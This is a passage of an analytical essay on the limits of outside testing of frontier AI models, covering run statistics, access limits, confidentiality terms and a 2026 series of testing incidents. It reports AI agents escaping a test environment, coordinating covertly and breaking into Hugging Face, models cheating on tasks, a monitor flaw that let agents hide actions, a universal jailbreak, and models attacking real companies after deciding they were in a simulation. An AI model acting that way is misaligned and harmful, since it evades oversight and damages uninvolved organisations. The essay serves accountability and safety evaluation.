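The same calculation shows how little a run of failures rules out. The last column below gives the success rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of failing every attempt, and 5% is a common cut-off for what remains plausible.

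| Runs without a success | Chance of this if the true rate is 2% | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Even thousands of simulations can leave few attempts per task, because a tester has to spread them across many tasks. Irregular's three suites for Astra contained 258 tasks. If a firm split 5,000 simulations evenly between two models and 258 tasks, each model would get about ten attempts at each task. A model with a 2% success rate on a task would then have an 82% chance of failing every attempt and appearing unable to do it.

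Whether a 2% success rate matters depends on how much each attempt costs. OpenAI recommends that testers consider reporting the expected cost of each success. If each run cost a hypothetical $100, an attacker would spend an average of $5,000 per success. Chris Canal of EquiStamp put the price of a serious unpublished flaw at $50,000 to $100,000, so the attacker might consider $5,000 cheap. The attempts would be much less worthwhile if the first few failures alerted the defenders.

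More runs help only if they are independent. If the tester forgot to give the model a tool it needs, the model will fail all 150 runs for the same reason, and the tester will learn no more than it would from one run.

### The GPT-5.5 example

A harness is the software around a model. It passes the model's commands to other programs, returns the results, stores notes and retries failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the important information from earlier in a long run.

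Compaction matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In a break-in with hundreds of steps, the model might find a password early and need it much later. If it can no longer see the early text by then, it may fail even though it had already solved the hard part. A harness with compaction can keep the password in a condensed record of the earlier steps. A tester using a simpler harness without compaction would record weaker performance from the same GPT-5.5 model.

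A small computing budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. In UK AISI's cyber-range tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. UK AISI has also used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. The cap makes the comparison fairer, but Shah reports that it understates what the models can do. OpenAI advises testers to call a result a lower bound if they have pushed elicitation as far as they can and performance is still improving.

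Elicitation also matters when testing safeguards. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They built a harness that applied the pattern automatically at every turn. A tester who could only type requests by hand might have judged the same safeguards much stronger.

OpenAI says it now advises outside evaluators on getting the most out of its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its programming tool. This makes an accidentally weak test less likely, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants low scores. But it also means that evaluators rely on the developer's advice about how to draw out its model's capabilities, and they cannot easily tell whether that advice is complete.

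### Which way the errors go

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step works. Limits on time, tokens, tools or attempts remove some chances of success and rarely add any, so they nearly always make a model look less dangerous. Irregular says some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. A model that cannot look up a published flaw lacks information that any criminal could find. Leaving the model's safeguards on also lowers its score.

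Access limits make a model look more dangerous than it is when they stop a tester from noticing that a success was not genuine. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A tester without time for this review, or without detailed records of what the model did, would have published the 13-hour estimate.

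Missing information can have the same effect. A tester who doesn't know what was in the training data may mistake a memorized solution for skill, and one who doesn't know which tools customers will get may give the model tools the released product doesn't allow. OpenAI points out that a budget far beyond what the assumed attacker could afford would also overstate the risk.

Limits on a tester's access weaken negative findings more than positive ones. If a tester shows that a model broke into a real product and has checked how, more time or better tools would not overturn that finding. A finding that the model could not break in applies only to the conditions of the test. "Limited help to skilled attackers" is largely a negative finding, so it needs a much fuller account of the tester's access than "the model found a serious flaw" does.

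### Anthropic and Claude Mythos 5.1

A developer can also refuse access altogether. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test the model before the release but had given access to similar American organisations. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

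Anthropic's only public explanation was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. The restriction does not explain much by itself, because UK AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected American organisations (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

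Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

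News outlets differ on whether this request caused the refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Mint, following Politico, says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request".

Anthropic might also have kept Mythos 5.1 back because of what UK AISI had reported a few weeks before the launch. AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations. It might have acted for the same safety reasons with Mythos 5.1, or out of embarrassment at the report, but no published evidence supports either explanation over the White House request.

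On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". There has been no public report of the institute testing Mythos 5.1 since.

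The episode partly supports the idea that a government institute is harder to drop than a private firm. Journalists noticed within days, and a minister lobbied for a change. A contracted tester that lost a client would have no minister to lobby for it. But by the time the policy changed, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for nearly six weeks. Outside testers may still find problems after a launch, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

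UK AISI could have learned something from Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 would have been a poor substitute because it blocks the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to limit access that are unrelated to the verdict. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven security risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support, and consulted developers, evaluators and security specialists.

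Charnock and colleagues give LLaMA as one example of how outside access can lead to a leak. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and somebody then put all of it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. A leak of a model with strong cyber capabilities and no safeguards would be much worse. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator working for several developers could accidentally pass one company's methods to another, which is a natural worry about a firm with Irregular's client list.

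The risk of model theft justifies limits on white-box access better than it justifies other limits, because someone who can see a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of it. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. But testers can run most cyber tests by sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so they don't need a copy that could leak.

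Security is a weak reason for limiting the number of runs. A firm that already has the model with its safeguards off learns few new secrets by trying a task 150 times instead of 50, and the developer can log every request. Extra queries do carry some risk, because someone could use the model's answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues also argue against blanket restrictions and want protections to match the risk of each kind of access. They acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples don't all come from outside testing.

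Release schedules are a more practical obstacle. Four weeks of testing can delay a launch and require staff to supervise it. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the tester judges a version nobody will use. Developers could reduce this problem by handing over a checkpoint early and asking the tester to repeat the most important tasks on the final version. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a single contact person to save staff time.

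These are reasons for a developer to limit a test, but they do not make a limited test more informative. A model that failed 50 times may still succeed in 5.8% of attempts, whether the tester stopped because of a security rule, a launch date or a developer's wish for good news.

### Stating what a test could not cover

OpenAI proposes that reports by outside evaluators state six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

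- the claim the test is meant to support
- what the tasks involve
- the model tested, with its tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the methods of elicitation
- the checks for cheating, refusals, memorised answers and deliberate failure

This would cover most of what readers need to interpret a negative finding, but it does not ask testers to list the requests the developer refused. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a firm ran 50 attempts because it thought 50 were enough or because the developer allowed no more. Refusals can matter in other outside work too, and METR and Redwood Research had gaps in the data they received for a 2026 investigation.

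A firm might report that a model "showed no ability to compromise hardened systems". It would be more useful to report that the model failed in all 50 attempts against one named type of system, with 10 million tokens per attempt. The firm would add that it had three days to test a checkpoint from two weeks before release, and that it asked for the final model and another week but received neither. It would also state that a success rate of up to about 6% remains plausible and that performance was still improving at the token limit.

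Testers could publish nearly all of this without helping an attacker, since the number of attempts and the length of a test don't show how to exploit a flaw. The list of access requests the client refused is more awkward to publish, because it makes the client look bad, and the client decides whether to hire the firm again. A firm would find it easier to include the list if every report had to have one, or if the contract guaranteed a minimum level of access and required the firm to report any shortfall.

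## Non-disclosure terms and control over publication

A tester with plenty of time and the right version of a model may still be unable to publish its findings. Developers have outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements before giving them access to an unreleased model, and the same contract often determines who controls the tester's report. Some of this control protects real secrets, but it can also keep readers from learning that a tester reached a worrying judgment about a model's hazards.

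### Four kinds of control

Suppose a firm drafts this finding: "With its safeguards off, the model broke into a widely used database in 12 of 40 attempts, through an unpatched flaw in the login page. We consider this a serious risk to companies that use the database." How much of this finding the public reads depends on the firm's contract.

A duty of confidentiality bars the firm from revealing certain information to anyone. Here it might cover the flaw, which attackers could use until the database's makers fix it. A right to comment on accuracy lets the developer read the draft and point out mistakes, such as that two of the successes were against an outdated version of the database. The firm still decides whether to change the text. A redaction right lets the developer remove the words about the login page, but the developer must allow the rest to be published. An approval right lets the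 developer block the whole report.

A developer's control over publication depends more on how the contract defines confidential information than on whether the developer's right is called redaction or approval. If only the flaw is confidential, the firm can publish its score and its judgment. If every output of an unreleased model is confidential, a developer with a redaction right can remove the score and leave the judgment without evidence. If the firm's own conclusions are confidential too, the developer can redact everything, which gives it the same control as an approval right.

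Testers also need to keep secrets, because developers would not give sensitive access to a group that leaked information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of secrecy that covers access to unreleased models, METR's relationships with developers, and its funding.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The testers could not have published them without permission, because the terms are confidential.

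The excerpts define confidential information to include anything the tester learns through the work about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research, whatever the tester itself produces (the "Supplier Work Product"), and the terms and conditions of the agreement. The tester must hold all of this in strict confidence and may use it only to do the job. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else.

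A firm's scores and conclusions are therefore confidential as soon as it writes them down, even if they contain nothing that OpenAI told it. The firm also can't tell readers what rights OpenAI had over its report. A list of the access requests that OpenAI refused would probably be confidential as well.

A separate clause on research publications gives some of this back. The tester may use its work for research, academic, scientific or educational purposes, on three conditions:

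- The use is not commercial.
- It discloses no confidential information, unless OpenAI has permitted this in writing beforehand.
- OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing.

The first condition is awkward for a security company, because a report on a famous model also advertises the company's services. OpenAI evidently doesn't apply the condition strictly to paid firms, since it names Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of work published after OpenAI's review.

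The second condition depends on what counts as a "Non-Public Model". OpenAI's definition covers any version or snapshot that it has not released to the general public by the planned publication date. Once a model launches, the condition therefore no longer restricts results from the released version. But cyber testers often work on an earlier checkpoint, or on a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI may never release either. Read literally, the clause keeps those results confidential even after the launch, although hazard judgments depend mostly on them.

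In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt allows a researcher to include results in a noncommercial publication if OpenAI has approved them or if they come from a generally available version. The researcher may also disclose what a law or court order requires, after making reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and letting OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts contains an exception for a tester that voluntarily warns a government institute or another developer, though the full agreements might.

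Two years is longer than the period covered by Irregular's verdicts on OpenAI's models, which run from o3 to Astra and span about a year and a half. If OpenAI had withheld a finding about o3 in April 2025, the two-year limit would have allowed its publication in April 2027, several models later and too late to affect anyone's decision about o3.

The time limit on confidentiality may not apply to paid security firms, which might then have to keep their results secret indefinitely. The clauses on work product and written approval refer to a "Supplier" that performs services, while the time limit refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so they could come from different contracts, and the one with the time limit seems to be written for academics.

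OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. The published contract excerpts do not restrict its review to those two grounds, and no published clause forbids OpenAI from rejecting a report for being too alarming. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but a firm would have to keep such a rejection secret.

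Testers' findings also reach the public through the developer's system card, which gives the developer a second kind of control. In survey answers reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as testers of o3 and says it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI writes the cards, so it decides which findings are relevant.

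### An example of selective publication

Suppose testers produce 100 findings about various models, 30 worrying and 70 reassuring. The public sees 40% of the worrying findings and 90% of the reassuring ones. These rates are invented.

| | Worrying | Reassuring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Published | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Not published | 18 | 7 | 25 |

Of the 75 published findings, 63 (84%) are reassuring. A reader who took them as typical would think that 16% of all findings are worrying, about half the true share, even though every published finding is accurate.

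Silence is informative too. If a reader knows that a test took place and sees no result, there is a 72% chance (18 in 25) that the result was worrying. In general, if w is the share of findings that are worrying, and testers publish a share p of the worrying ones and r of the reassuring ones, the chance that an unpublished finding is worrying is

w(1 − p) / [w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − r)].

When testers publish worrying and reassuring findings at the same rate (p = r), the chance that an unpublished finding is worrying equals w, the share of all findings that are worrying. If 70% of findings are reassuring, and testers publish 90% of those and 80% of the worrying ones, then 72% of published findings are reassuring, which is close to the true share. An unpublished finding then has a 46% chance of being worrying, compared with 30% for all findings.

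Readers can make this inference only if they know about the test. If the contract is secret and the developer does not mention the tester, readers see the 75 published findings and do not know that 25 others exist.

Developers deny that they choose which findings can be published based on the results. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and Irregular was able to publish its serious verdict on Astra. Nobody has published data on how often worrying findings are released compared with reassuring ones.

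But even an honest review for sensitive information can have the same effect as choosing which findings to publish by their results. Worrying cyber findings are more likely than reassuring ones to describe an unpatched flaw or a working method of attack, so a careful reviewer will delay or cut more of them. A tester may also leave a finding out of its draft to avoid an expected dispute. The public record can therefore be more reassuring than the full set of findings, even if neither the reviewer nor the tester intends this.

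Some testers say publicly when they have not given an assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the models Apollo has worked on and states that it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The page entry doesn't give the reason, but readers know to ask. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. If AVERI and Google had agreed on this before the test, the missing score is not evidence that Gemini did badly.

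### METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how a redaction right works in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on the ExploitGym hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

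OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how good the company's own investigation was. They also could not examine the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

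The investigators received much of the data late. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. During that visit and a second one, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and on a third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents using the message board. They already had some of these. By then they had spent six days at the company.

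The extra data changed how the investigators understood "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages. They had at first thought it was a stage in one of the group's projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the group's work. If they had published after two days, they might have missed one of the main coordinators.

OpenAI could have given the investigators a fuller set of transcripts at the start, but its own investigation was still under way and its staff were unusually busy. The investigators thanked OpenAI for inviting them back and answering their questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have provided the rest of the transcripts if nobody had asked.

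The investigators had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which was nearly everything they had seen. As a limit on this power, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cuts noted in the text. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe it, the statement would have had to include that fact.

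The redactions they describe include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. Some of the trade secrets were also relevant evidence, because knowing how OpenAI trained the agents could help a reader understand why they cheated.

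In response to OpenAI's feedback, which covered more than secrets, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes are hard for outsiders to judge. A report can keep all its conclusions and still leave readers less worried because the worst finding appears later.

In a footnote, the investigators say that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

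The investigators took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They describe feeling pressure because they wanted future access. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since they wanted outsiders to investigate other incidents too, but it still affected how they wrote about a company that had done them a favour. A contracted cyber tester has the same reason to keep developers willing to grant access, and it also risks losing its fee.

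METR and Redwood had weaker rights in another exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from this summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

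Outsiders can judge redactions better when an independent reviewer has read the full text. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on the sabotage risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the quality of the report's argument and the redactions for the public version. Readers still have to trust METR's account, but METR has seen the redacted text.

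### The October talks and Anthropic's tiers

Embedded evaluators see much more of a company than ordinary testers do, so disputes over publication terms began as soon as developers promised to admit these evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

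Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, however, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were considering having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

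That last measure could be harmful if developers applied it to whole firms, because it would protect secrets by making each firm depend on a single client.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but that for new firms it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

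OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms it published in 2025, which require testers to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI may have changed its contracts since then, or its reply may have referred only to embedded evaluators. The reply is also inconsistent with the summer's monitoring exercise, in which the researchers could not disclose redactions on their own. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but did not say whose contract it was.

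By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had become easier, and a week later the company announced three tiers of access, as Reuters reported:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge in public.
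- Evaluators in the third tier have access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says that Anthropic can also redact these categories, among others. METR may explain what kind of material Anthropic has removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

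The grounds for redaction are set beforehand, which limits Anthropic's power, and "too alarming" is not among the known grounds. How well this limit works depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. For example, a model's cyber abilities may be connected with its design, and the two sides could disagree about where the design ends.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests for biological risk, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

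New evaluators may misread a company's systems or reveal a secret by accident, which is a reason to start them on tighter terms. But a right to comment would deal with most errors, and a redaction right would deal with secrets. An approval right would also let the developer stop a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. It also gives the evaluator much the same reason to please the developer as a firm hoping for another contract has, because the developer decides after the first job whether to promote the evaluator to the second tier.

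### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside tester also depends on the developer's employees being willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people, whom news reports identified as the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI and the researchers give different accounts of why they were dismissed.

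OpenAI told AFP that the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* adds that this included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer OpenAI statement from 9 October. In it, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public. It also said that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns and has never fired anyone for doing so. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

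Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter from the three researchers, which says that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

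The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without making it worse, or it may have used a vague rule to remove people whose views it disliked. Wang argued that employees could now lose their jobs for raising concerns or for working closely with outside safety groups. Even if the dismissals were fair, employees who cannot tell which conversations OpenAI punished have good reason to say less to any outside tester. UA.News reports that Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

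### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. The four organisations can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

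The terms vary a good deal between the four. Apollo has the most detailed published terms, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models might secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

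Apollo may not publish something it learned by talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found it in the logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish a claim for which there is no other evidence.

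Transluce has six weeks for its assessment and cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that scope. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will also publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its independence from OpenAI is not obvious, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

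The main objection is that assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Thezvi reports that all three dismissed researchers think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

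Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but this point comes from Apollo's own announcement. Such broad grounds could undo part of the protection against selective redaction, because OpenAI would not need to redact an unwelcome document it had never shared. Apollo's reports are to list the questions it couldn't assess, so some of these gaps should be visible.

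OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally. Thezvi welcomed the four projects as useful work that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept, but agreed that they fell short of the promise.

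### Which terms reach paid cyber firms

Almost none of the rights that evaluators gained in the autumn of 2026 clearly extend to firms that developers pay to test cyber capability. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's four agreements cover alignment, monitoring and the study of models' inner workings. None covers testing how well a model can attack computer systems. Anthropic gives its widest publication rights to only one evaluator, an unpaid nonprofit.

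| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | Can the tester disclose redactions? | Does it cover paid cyber testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms | Yes | Not stated | Yes, at least for Irregular's GPT-5 work |
| Hugging Face inquiry | It can redact anything non-public | Yes, in a summary statement | No |
| OpenAI monitoring exercise | Only a broad summary is public | Not independently | No |
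| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | Not stated | Probably Faculty |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | No | Yes | No known case |
| Apollo at OpenAI | It can redact confidential information | Yes | No |

The oldest terms are the ones that most clearly apply to a paid cyber firm. OpenAI named Irregular's GPT-5 assessment when it explained its review process, so OpenAI reviewed Irregular's work for confidentiality and accuracy. If the same terms still applied in 2026, OpenAI also approved Irregular's posts on GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra, including the note that called its own "High" rating conservative. Readers can't tell whether Irregular wrote that note unprompted or changed anything after OpenAI's review, and under the 2025 terms the firm could not tell them without permission.

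Faculty is the closest example at Anthropic, because Anthropic pays Faculty's parent company and Faculty's work includes red-teaming. In September, the two companies had still not settled how Faculty would report its findings. Anthropic has since said that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms, and that its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage and have more limited publication rights. This suggests that Faculty's arrangement belongs in the first tier, but neither company has confirmed it.

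Irregular's contracts with Anthropic are not public either, and no source places the firm in any of the three tiers. Irregular might not meet Anthropic's definition of independence because some of its income comes from developers' fees, but Anthropic chose Faculty even though Faculty meets that definition only partly.

Secret contracts also make it hard to know why a paid firm stays silent, as Irregular did about the incidents in its own tests. The firm may have had nothing to add, preferred not to comment, or been waiting for a client's permission. Under terms like those of 2025, it would need permission even to explain its silence publicly.

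## The Irregular incidents of 2026: what a paid tester told its clients and the public

Between January and July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations while Irregular was testing them for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but Irregular's machines had a working connection. The incidents embarrassed both Irregular and its clients, so none had an obvious reason to publicise them. There is little other public evidence of how a contracted tester behaves in that position.

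### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network. Irregular had given one of the fictional companies a name that a real website also used. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application.

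The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company existed but carried on regardless. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it decided its target was real.

OpenAI's case resembled the attack by Opus 4.7. OpenAI says one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target. Meta also reported a break-in at one company. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Gemini entered the three companies' systems in May and that, according to Google, it stopped in all three cases. The article also links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI says the two matters are separate.

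### Who told whom, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first reports |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
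| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular tells Meta and Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its report |
| 9 September | Anthropic reveals the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a *Wall Street Journal* report |
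| 3 November | Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blames human error and time pressure |

Irregular told its other clients within days of hearing from Anthropic, but the public learned of the four clients' incidents over seven weeks. Google told The Guardian that it saw no need for a public announcement because Gemini had not damaged the three companies. It did notify the authorities and make sure that the companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

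Because the events were disclosed gradually, someone following the announcements could easily have believed that four labs had lost control of four models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this would be a story about what models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a story about managing a supplier.

### Where the accounts conflict

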